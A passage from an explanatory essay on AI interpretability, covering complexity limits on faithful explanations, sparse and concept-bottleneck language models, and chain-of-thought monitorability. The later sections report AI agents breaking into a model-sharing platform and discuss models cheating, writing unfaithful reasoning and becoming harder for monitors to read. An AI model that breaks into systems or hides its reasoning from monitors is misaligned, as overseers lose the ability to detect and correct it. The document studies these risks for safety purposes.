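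The inequality holds because the explanation can serve as part of a program that prints y. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of each output. A standard method assigns every output a codeword of about −log Q(y|x) bits, so likely outputs get short codewords. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together make a program that turns x into y, and this program can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The term 2 log(L|e| + 1) counts the bits used to mark where the explanation ends, about 27 for an explanation of 12,000 bits.

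Suzuki and Wang get from this to the four conditions by averaging each term over the inputs and correct outputs in the environment. An environment is complex when the average of C(y|x) is large. If the AI performs well in such an environment, the average log perplexity is small, so a completely faithful explanation has to be long.

### How long an explanation the inequality rules out

C(y|x) can't be much greater than the length of y, because a program can simply contain y and print it. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation of what the AI does with one input to be much longer than the output. A 300-word answer has about 1,700 characters, or 12,000 bits at seven bits per character. Even if the answer were completely random and the AI predicted it perfectly, the inequality would rule out only explanations shorter than about 300 words.

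Suzuki and Wang calculate that a small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per weight, while someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. This shows that nobody can read the weights, but not that every complete explanation is as long as the weights. For a 300-word answer, the inequality's minimum is nearly five million times shorter than the weights.

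The minimum is often lower still, because perplexity accounts for some of the complexity. If the correct output is a series of coin tosses, the best possible AI can only guess, and "it guesses each toss at random" is a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang show that the gap can nevertheless be arbitrarily large. In their example environment, the correct output is always the same long, random-looking string. An AI that always prints this string performs perfectly, and its explanation has to contain the whole string, but "it always prints the following" is still easy to understand.

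An explanation of the whole AI has to cover every input. Suzuki and Wang note that, apart from a constant, it must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input. Their definitions also allow many questions to be treated as one long input, which gives a stronger limit. Suppose an AI correctly gives the phone numbers of a million people, and each number is ten random digits. Together the numbers contain about 33 million bits, so a complete explanation of the AI needs roughly that many.

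Nobody could memorise a phone book of that size, but people use phone books easily because they can look up one name at a time. Suzuki and Wang assume that people can't understand an explanation that is too long, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long explanation might be very regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, and reply that it would then have a short equivalent. A phone book is long and irregular but still usable, so their conclusion depends on requiring one person to take in the whole explanation.

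It is also uncertain how complex real environments are in the required sense. Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can realistically calculate their measure for a task such as conversation. They hypothesise that no short program could do such a task well, citing the poor quality of text generation before large language models. Like Cheng's argument from expert systems, this evidence covers the programs people managed to write, not all possible programs.

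Another of their results shows why the choice of complexity measure matters. Suzuki and Wang first measured the complexity of the whole environment as the length of the shortest program that gives the correct probability of every output. They proved that an AI with a short, completely faithful explanation can perform almost perfectly even when this complexity is enormous. Their construction starts with a simple AI and an environment that behaves the same way, then makes one extremely long, random-looking output slightly more likely and another output slightly less likely. Like the lender's 1,000 exceptions, this change makes an exact description much longer, because it must now include the long output, but an AI that ignores the change loses almost no performance.

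### What the theorems imply for capability

Rao's theorem limits how short an exact explanation of a given model can be. It doesn't prevent someone from training a different, readable model, such as a scorecard, which is its own complete explanation. To show that requiring explainability lowers capability, one would also have to show that the best models for a task are too complex to understand. Complexity alone doesn't make a model capable, since a long table of random answers is useless despite being about as complex as a table of its size can be.

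The inequality that Suzuki and Wang proved is relevant to capability because it includes perplexity. If a law limited complete explanations to a million bits, no AI that complied could know all the phone numbers in the 33-million-bit example. This would be a real loss, but it would come from the limit on length. It would most clearly affect knowledge that an AI has to memorise, such as names and dates. A law would not cause this loss if it let complete explanations be as long as necessary, provided that people could look up and understand each part.

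The theorems show that no advance in interpretability research will produce an explanation of a sufficiently complex model that is both short and exact. They don't show that training for interpretability makes a model worse, because neither paper trains a readable model and an opaque one to compare them.

Both results rule out only exact matches, so they largely don't cover partial explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave mostly faithful explanations to future work. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) examines how well small decision trees can approximate complicated models. A complete layered explanation is still subject to the minimum length, but readers can stop at the level of detail they need.

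### Explanations that a computer can check

A partial explanation is more useful if people know how much it leaves out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this for very small models. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

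The researchers then worked out how the models did it. Each model gives more attention to larger numbers, multiplying it by about 3.4 for every increase of 1, and copies the number that gets the most. "It prints the largest number" is a short explanation of such a model. As in the lender example, the rule is wrong about a small share of inputs, which a complete explanation would have to describe.

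Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) proves how often it is right. This took about 2^47 operations and needed no understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs. In one, they split the model into three parts, checked each separately and assumed the worst about the order of the numbers. This proof took about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and showed that the models are right at least 95.3% of the time on average. A proof that relied on more of the explanation took about 2^21 operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

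The guarantees are lower than the true accuracy because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover. The models contain small, noise-like irregularities that have little effect in practice, but their worst-case effects add up from one part of the model to the next. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to the method, and it would probably be more serious in a network with many layers.

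*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a model's internal mechanism, however researchers found it. A more accurate explanation gives a better guarantee, and a simpler one makes the proof shorter. Rao's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a computer can prove that an explanation is right about at least 95% of inputs even if it is wrong about some, and nobody has to read the proof. But an applicant can't know from a guarantee about 95% of files whether the explanation is right about theirs.

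### Advice to regulators

Rao concludes that regulators can't combine unrestricted AI capability, explanations that people can understand and negligible error in those explanations. They can limit the complexity of models, accept some error, or accept that people won't understand the models. This conclusion again relies on worst-case error, where one wrong output is enough to make the error count. The lender's short rule has an average error of 0.1% when all files are equally common, which regulators might well consider negligible.

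Rao advises regulators to state both how complex an explanation may be and how much error it may contain, and to check that the combination is possible before requiring it. Explanations for riskier uses should meet stricter limits on error, which for the riskiest might mean restricting the model's complexity. Requirements should also depend on the explanation's purpose, since an auditor and an applicant need different things. This advice is sensible even without the theorems. But nobody can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of a real model, so regulators would have to use a practical substitute, such as the number of rules in a list.

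Rao also suggests that the AI Act's requirement of "sufficient transparency" in high-risk systems may conflict with accuracy. But transparency can be sufficient without being complete, and the EU's rights to an explanation concern individual decisions, so the theorem gives little reason to think that complying with the law is impossible.

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. They want governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. This assumption is reasonable for a large language model but false for a scorecard, because a scorecard's complete explanation fits on one page. A regulator who assumed it for every system would stop asking for complete explanations even where lenders could easily provide them.

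## The measured cost of building interpretable language models

The impossibility proofs involve no trained models, but two companies have built interpretable language models and compared them with ordinary ones. OpenAI found a very large cost, while Guide Labs, whose business is interpretable models, found a small one.

### Setting most weights to zero

Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because they pack several concepts into the same unit, as Ball described, and spread single concepts over many units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by removing most of the connections between units. They trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code, and each training step had two parts:

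1. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, as in ordinary training.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps only the largest ones, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero.

A weight set to zero at one training step can become nonzero at the next, because each step adjusts all the weights, including those at zero, and then keeps only the largest. Training therefore determines which connections to keep as well as how strong they should be. The number of nonzero weights allowed falls over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 999 weights in 1,000 end up as zero. With so few connections, a unit can't easily take part in many concepts at once.

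The researchers left one component dense, a table of how likely each of the model's 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) is to follow any given token. The table has about 4.2 million entries, far too many to read, but anyone can look up a single entry and see what it does. Adding the table improved the model's predictions and meant the sparse weights did not have to store the same information.

### Finding the circuit for a task

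To test whether the models were easier to read, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each giving the model some Python code and two possible continuations. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to the two in different ways. In a third, it has to use a file's name to choose whether the program should open the file for reading or for writing.

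For each task, the researchers looked for the circuit, the small part of the network that carries out the behaviour. They gave every unit a switch and ran a second round of training that left the weights alone and adjusted only the switches, to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of units left on)

where λ sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller circuit. Switching a unit off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer carries any information about the current input. The researchers then took the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of roughly 86%.

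Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller, on average, than circuits in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit for a task, the sparse model did much worse at that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing quotations has just 12 units and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
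2. When it is time to close the text, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

A programmer could turn this into a few lines of code. Working it out took a researcher about a day, and the team did the same for only two other tasks, which they chose because the circuits also looked simple. They were less certain about those two, although one of the explanations let them predict inputs on which the model would fail.

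Even the quotation circuit explains only part of what its components do. The main ones have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9. The others presumably matter for different behaviour. The circuits also did worse on a stricter test of faithfulness, which replaced the supposedly irrelevant values with ones from other text instead of averages.

### What the sparse models cost

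Gao and colleagues measured capability by prediction loss and interpretability by the average number of connections in a circuit. When they kept a model's total size fixed and made it sparser, its circuits shrank and its predictions got worse. At a given model size, a developer therefore has to trade capability against interpretability.

Larger models had a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. When the team made a model wider without increasing the number of nonzero weights, it predicted code better and its circuits got smaller. One reason is that the pattern of connections can hold more information when there are more places to put each connection. Specifying which 1,000 weights to keep out of a million takes about 11,400 bits, while specifying 1,000 out of a billion takes about 21,400. More training data also improved the models' predictions but generally made their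 circuits larger.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to use. Some of this is due to the training method, which leaves many units permanently inactive. The researchers expect to improve this method. Some is due to hardware, because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the parts built for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else.

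The team thinks that even chips designed for sparse models could not close this gap, because fetching weights one at a time takes extra wiring. They consider sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They would still like to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for researchers to study.

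This is strong evidence that one way of making language models readable takes much more compute, though a better method might produce the same small circuits with less. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". That is close to Wolfram's view, but tasks such as closing quotation marks are too easy to test this possibility.

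### Routing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores how strongly each of a list of human-readable concepts applies to the input, then makes its prediction from those scores alone. A lender's version might take an applicant's bank statements, score "unstable income" at 0.9 and "heavy debts" at 0.2, and combine the two scores into an estimate of risk. A loan officer could see that unstable income was the main reason for a refusal and correct that score if it was wrong.

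A strict bottleneck loses any information that the concepts don't cover. If people who move money between accounts just before payday tend to default, and no concept describes that habit, the model can't use it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, a hybrid model with a side channel that carries information past the concepts. The side channel recovers some of the lost accuracy, but the concepts no longer account for everything that affects the prediction.

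*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents the hybrid design used for Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights that Guide Labs described in August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it offers the model through its product Clarity, but it has also released the model, so outsiders can check at least some of the claims.

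No existing list of concepts was broad enough for a general language model, so the team made one. They had another language model attach short tags to 44 million passages from websites, academic papers, code and other sources. They then grouped about 14 million different tags by meaning, dropped the incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, mostly topics but also some tones of voice and other attributes. A smaller model then labelled each passage in the training data, which totalled more than a trillion tokens, with the concepts it contained.

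To test whether people could recognise the concepts, the team showed nine annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. The annotators judged the words to form a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and to be incoherent in 17%. In a second test, annotators rated possible names for the same word lists without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI-generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human-written ones 3.50, though this test covered only 34 concepts.

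Most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer. At each position in a text, it produces a long list of numbers, h, which an ordinary model would turn directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + leftover

The named part has a fixed list of numbers for each of the 33,732 concepts and multiplies each list by how strongly its concept applies. The unnamed part does the same with about 101,000 further concepts that the model learns in training and that have no labels. The leftover part is whatever the concepts miss. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, each token's score is exactly the sum of the scores from the three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at a time.

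The named concepts affect what the model writes. Strengthening a concept inside the model usually increased its presence in the text, but also made the writing worse. In an early version, about a third of the concepts did not respond to strengthening. Extra training improved the results and left scores on standard tests almost unchanged.

### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues measured the cost by training models with and without the concept layer, using two designs. One predicts the next token, as most language models do. The other, which Steerling-8B uses, is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens. For each amount of computation, they trained models of several sizes, estimated the lowest loss that any size could reach, and fitted a curve:

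lowest loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation, a is a constant, and b determines how quickly the loss falls. For next-token models, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. The models with concepts therefore did not fall further behind as computation increased.

They may only appear to improve faster. The list of concepts is equally long for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This handicaps the smallest models and makes the later improvement look steeper. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow.

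The models in this comparison used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, which is narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" of computation the team describes. Models without concepts used at most 10²⁰ operations and those with concepts used at least 10¹⁹, so the two groups overlap over a factor of only about ten. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these models, and the team didn't train a version of it without concepts.

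A second type of curve includes a minimum loss that no amount of computation can go below. For next-token models, the fitted minimum was 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. A concept layer can't make text itself more predictable, so the data were probably too limited to locate the minimum. The same type of curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. Such predictions make it easier to plan larger interpretable models, but they don't show how well an ordinary model would have done with the same computation.

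The team also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers on a general knowledge test (MMLU) and on school maths problems (GSM8K), and its average across seven tests.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
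| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. It beats the two weakest models and is well behind the other four. The version trained to follow instructions was further behind, averaging 33.6% on six tests, about 26% below the average of five similar models.

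These gaps don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in training data, design and computation. The team also made mistakes unrelated to interpretability. They hid too many tokens late in training, which lowered the model's general-knowledge scores, and included too little maths and code. Further training repaired much of the damage, but a better-run project might have produced a stronger model with the same concept layer.

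### How much bypasses the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues calculate how much each prediction relies on the leftover by comparing the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score, ignoring their signs:

leftover share = |leftover| / (|named| + |unnamed| + |leftover|)

On average, the share was 14.9% after the main training, 12.4% after the further training and 10.7% in the version that follows instructions.

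The share that bypasses the named concepts is larger than this, because Madsen and colleagues count the unnamed concepts as explained. They give only a combined figure for named and unnamed concepts, so the named share is uncertain. A researcher may be able to work out what an unnamed concept represents, but until someone does, it is no use to a loan applicant who wants a reason.

A small leftover can also change which token scores higher. Suppose the named concepts add 3.0 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 2.0 and the leftover adds 0.7. The leftover's share is 0.7/5.7, or about 12%. But it raises the token's total score from 1.0 to 1.7, enough to overtake another token that scores 1.2.

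The researchers removed the leftover from a smaller model, which forced every prediction through the named and unnamed concepts. The model lost enough capability that they kept the leftover. This is direct evidence that making a model fully explainable reduces its capability, at least for this design.

Even without the leftover, the concepts would explain only the model's final step. The transformer that decides how strongly each concept applies contains about 96% of the weights, and it is as opaque as any other. A lender might learn that the concept "financial distress" led to a refusal without learning how the model detected distress in the file. Steerling-8B can also estimate which input words mattered most, which would help but wouldn't show how the model combined them. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

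A concept's name may be incomplete too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. Someone checking a hiring model for sex discrimination could miss this information when reading the list of concepts. The team trained the model to discourage such leakage, but an AI judge rated the match between concepts' names and the words they favour at only 3.81 out of 5.

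### Why the two costs differ

OpenAI's method constrains almost every weight in the model so that people can trace a behaviour from input to output. Guide Labs left the transformer mostly unchanged and added a readable layer near the end. Its much smaller performance penalty is not surprising, because the added layer is a small part of a large model and chips can still multiply dense blocks of numbers.

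The two teams also measured different things. OpenAI measured how small a sparse model's circuits are, which doesn't show whether every unit in them has a clear meaning. Guide Labs mainly measured how much Steerling-8B's predictions pass through concepts, which doesn't show whether anyone can follow how the model computes those concepts. The results are therefore compatible, because making a model's last step readable can take away little of its capability for a given amount of compute, even if making the rest readable takes away much more.

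Neither result shows how much capability would be lost by requiring full explainability, because neither model is fully explainable. Under a law requiring it, Steerling-8B's developers would have to remove the leftover, name the remaining concepts and explain the underlying transformer. Removing the leftover already reduced capability, and nobody has measured the effect of the other two steps.

The sparse models are also far from fully explained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models have a short description that holds for all kinds of text, not just one task. They set a weight to zero, found the places where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model suggest what those places had in common. In another sparse model, for example,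 one weight mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

They then restored the weight only where the description applied. If the description was good, this should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover no more than 25%. The description also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of all positions, since one that applied everywhere would pass without explaining anything.

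About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed the test. The rest may have longer descriptions, or ones that the language model failed to find. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even so, the result suggests that people understand less of a sparse model than the 20 tasks imply.

### What people can read in ordinary models

Methods for studying an ordinary model after training don't reduce its capability, because they leave it unchanged. If these methods worked well enough, developers would have little reason to give up capability by using sparse weights or concept layers.

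Some readable structure appears without any such constraint. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, recounts that researchers inspecting language networks in the mid-2010s found individual units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Nobody had trained the networks to have them. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders, the method Ball praised, were extracting concepts from models with billions of weights.

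These concepts are not always reliable. Barez and colleagues list several problems, including duplicated concepts and concepts that change when researchers repeat the analysis from a different random starting point. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. They have a commercial interest in criticising the method because their product avoids it, but the instability is still a problem for anyone who wants a faithful explanation, since a loan applicant could get different reasons from two analyses of the same model.

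Circuits in ordinary models are also harder to read. According to the OpenAI team, one method based on sparse autoencoders needs thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Another method has produced smaller circuits for a range of behaviours in commercial models, but it doesn't fully explain what determines which earlier words those models use.

Single weights in ordinary models are almost entirely unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories, and found that 9.6% of the sampled weights passed their test in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, only 0.4% passed. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model people understand, because dense models spread concepts over many weights. Single weights are therefore probably the wrong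 place to look, and a group of weights might have a clear description even if none of its members does.

How much of a current model people understand depends on whether they are trying to recognise a concept, trace a behaviour or account for every weight. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

OpenAI's researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect.

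If this worked for larger models, people could use the efficient dense model and study the readable sparse one. The sparse model would still be expensive to train, and as an after-the-fact explanation it might not match the dense model everywhere. The team therefore suggests building sparse models only for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. That would give up on explaining everything a model does, but it might explain some of the behaviour that matters most for safety.

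## The cost of keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers can look for behaviour such as deception without first building a sparse model, by reading the text that most leading language models write before they answer. This text, called visible reasoning or chain of thought, partly explains the answer. No law required it. Developers trained models to write it because it helped the models reach correct answers.

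### Why models write out their steps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. To answer 17 × 24 immediately, it has to compute 408 in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, those results become part of its input, and it only has to add them.

Users once got a model to write out its reasoning by telling it to "think step by step". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so makes the reasoning that led to them more likely. OpenAI argues that this text should be informative because training doesn't punish the model for anything it writes there and favours steps that help to reach the answer.

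Neither reason guarantees that the text will stay readable, because training rewards reasoning steps that help the model, whether or not people can read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls the chance to read this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

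Visible reasoning also leaves much unexplained. A loan model might write that two late payments outweigh a good income, but it produces each of those words through billions of operations that nobody can follow.

A model's written reasoning may not be a true account of how it reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two ordinary ways this happens. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has read the question and then write a justification, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made. Or it may need the extra tokens to do its calculations, while the words describe something else.

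### Faithfulness and monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning, usually another AI model, can tell what the model is doing. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's summary, Guan, Wang and colleagues point out that reasoning can be monitorable or faithful without being both. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't use faithful reasoning written in French.

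Unfaithful reasoning can be useful too. A loan model might write "I ignored the postcode" whenever the postcode changed its decision, and at no other time. The statement would always be false, but a bank that had noticed the pattern could use it to find every affected applicant.

Researchers have largely turned to monitorability because they can measure it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that measuring faithfulness directly would require interpreting the model's internal computation, which nobody can fully do. Monitorability may be enough for a developer who wants to stop a model from cheating, but not for a refused applicant who wants the real reason. Full explainability would require faithfulness as well. Any capability lost by keeping a model monitorable is therefore the result of a much weaker requirement than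 full explainability.

### How researchers measure it

Guan and colleagues ask a monitor to predict something specific about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a programming task, and score the result as

monitorability = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it correctly leaves alone)

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

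Calculating the score requires knowing the truth, which is difficult when the question is why a model gave an answer. One solution is to ask the model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint must be responsible for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points. The monitor gets full marks for the first part of the score if it flags at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the answers that match the hint.

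This standard is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint accounts for 80 of the 85 points. A monitor could miss a quarter of the cases where the model follows the hint and still receive a full score.

OpenAI ran 13 tests on its own models and a few from other developers, and found most of the models fairly monitorable. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But monitorability varied by subject, and was very low in a test of whether models side with the user when judging who was wrong in a personal dispute.

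Emmons and colleagues used an easier method. They had a language model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer. They graded only reasoning that led to correct answers on hard problems, where a model is more likely to need its written steps. Five models from 2025 all scored at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage.

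Those scores show that the text explained how to reach the answer, but the model may have reached it another way. A student who copies an answer and then writes out a perfect derivation would also get full marks for coverage.

### Training for solutions that can be checked

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that making a model's solutions easier to check can make the model less accurate. They trained a large language model, the prover, to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including wrong ones written to look convincing. The prover's solutions became easier for people to check, but the prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer.

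Some loss is unsurprising when training has two goals instead of one. The experiment also provides little evidence about faithfulness, since a solution can be easy to check without describing how the model found it. For example, mathematicians usually leave their failed attempts out of published proofs.

Developers of current reasoning models mostly avoid putting this kind of pressure on the reasoning itself. A speaker in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* warned that rewarding reasoning for looking good can make it less truthful. Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that badly designed rewards for the answer alone can also make the reasoning less informative. The remaining ways to keep reasoning readable, such as choosing a different size of model, are less direct.

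### The monitorability tax

A larger network can do more work internally before it writes each token, so OpenAI's researchers suspected that larger models might be harder to monitor. They trained a series of models, varying the computation used for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) by a factor of about 100. They then gave every model the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and programming problems and tested it at several levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much it writes before answering.

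In general, a small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the price of this switch a "monitorability tax". It has two parts, which an invented example can separate:

- **Computation:** A large model that reasons briefly solves 70% of a set of problems. A smaller one also solves 70%, but only by writing so much more that it uses three times as much computation.
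- **Capability:** If the developer had spent that extra computation on letting the large model write more, it would have solved 73%. Choosing the smaller model therefore costs three percentage points.

In OpenAI's experiments, the capability loss was small and the gain in monitorability was large, which is reasonable grounds for thinking the loss was acceptable for models of that time. But the team trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison. The capability tests covered only maths, science and programming. OpenAI also didn't count the extra time users would spend waiting for an answer.

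More reinforcement learning did not seem to increase the tax. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability through two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, it rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run.

A developer can also use extra computation to improve monitorability in individual cases. When OpenAI's researchers asked a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the reply, monitorability improved. The reply alone helped less. A bank could limit the extra computation by asking follow-up questions only about loan decisions that looked suspicious.

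Whether it is worth keeping a model's reasoning readable depends on what monitoring that reasoning catches. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the break-in if it had been running.

### Whether monitorability comes free with training

Early gains in monitorability, like those in OpenAI's two runs, led some researchers to call it a "free gift" of training for capability. In February 2026, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju's *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tested this on two small open models, with about 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights. They rewarded the models only for correct answers in the right format, and varied the training problems. The instruction-following problems required answers to meet explicit constraints.

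The table shows how much monitorability rose, averaged over both models, on the scale where guessing scores 0.25.

| Training problems | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

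Most of the gain came early, and its size depended on the problems. The early figures somewhat overstate it because they use the best score from any point in the first 300 steps, which would include lucky fluctuations as well as real improvement.

Capability kept rising in most of the runs, but it correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with monitorability, so monitorability was not simply a by-product of capability. Training on instruction following alone produced some of the largest gains in monitorability without the steady rise in capability seen elsewhere.

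If monitorability and capability don't move together, a developer may be able to raise monitorability without giving up capability. Xiong and colleagues trained the models on the other three kinds of problem and then on instruction following. Peak monitorability was 0.64 for the larger model, compared with 0.54 without the extra stage, and 0.57 for the smaller one, compared with 0.42. The models with the extra stage also trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

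Xiong and colleagues did find one conflict between performance and monitorability. Letting models write longer reasoning during training could improve performance while holding back the gains in monitorability. This seems at odds with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, but OpenAI mainly varied how much finished models wrote, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the length limit during training.

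Xiong and colleagues trace the gains mainly to the models giving less varied responses and attending more to the question. A monitor could therefore predict the models better, but the written reasoning was no more faithful, because the answers did not depend on it more strongly than before.

Developers may also be able to train for monitorability directly. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output:

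mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty left after reading the reasoning

If a loan model approves half of all applicants, a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the mutual information between the reasoning and the decision is about 0.53 bits. The method doesn't reward the reasoning for looking good to a monitor, and nobody has to label examples of good reasoning.

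Anwar and Bakker tried the extra stage on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped with ordinary models, and the gains came with more faithful reasoning. The stage takes additional computation, but if it works on the largest models, developers might not have to choose smaller ones.

### Hard problems solved without written steps

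The measurements from 2025 may already understate the cost for newer models. According to Davies and Bearman, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and a much wider range of tasks that the model could do without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

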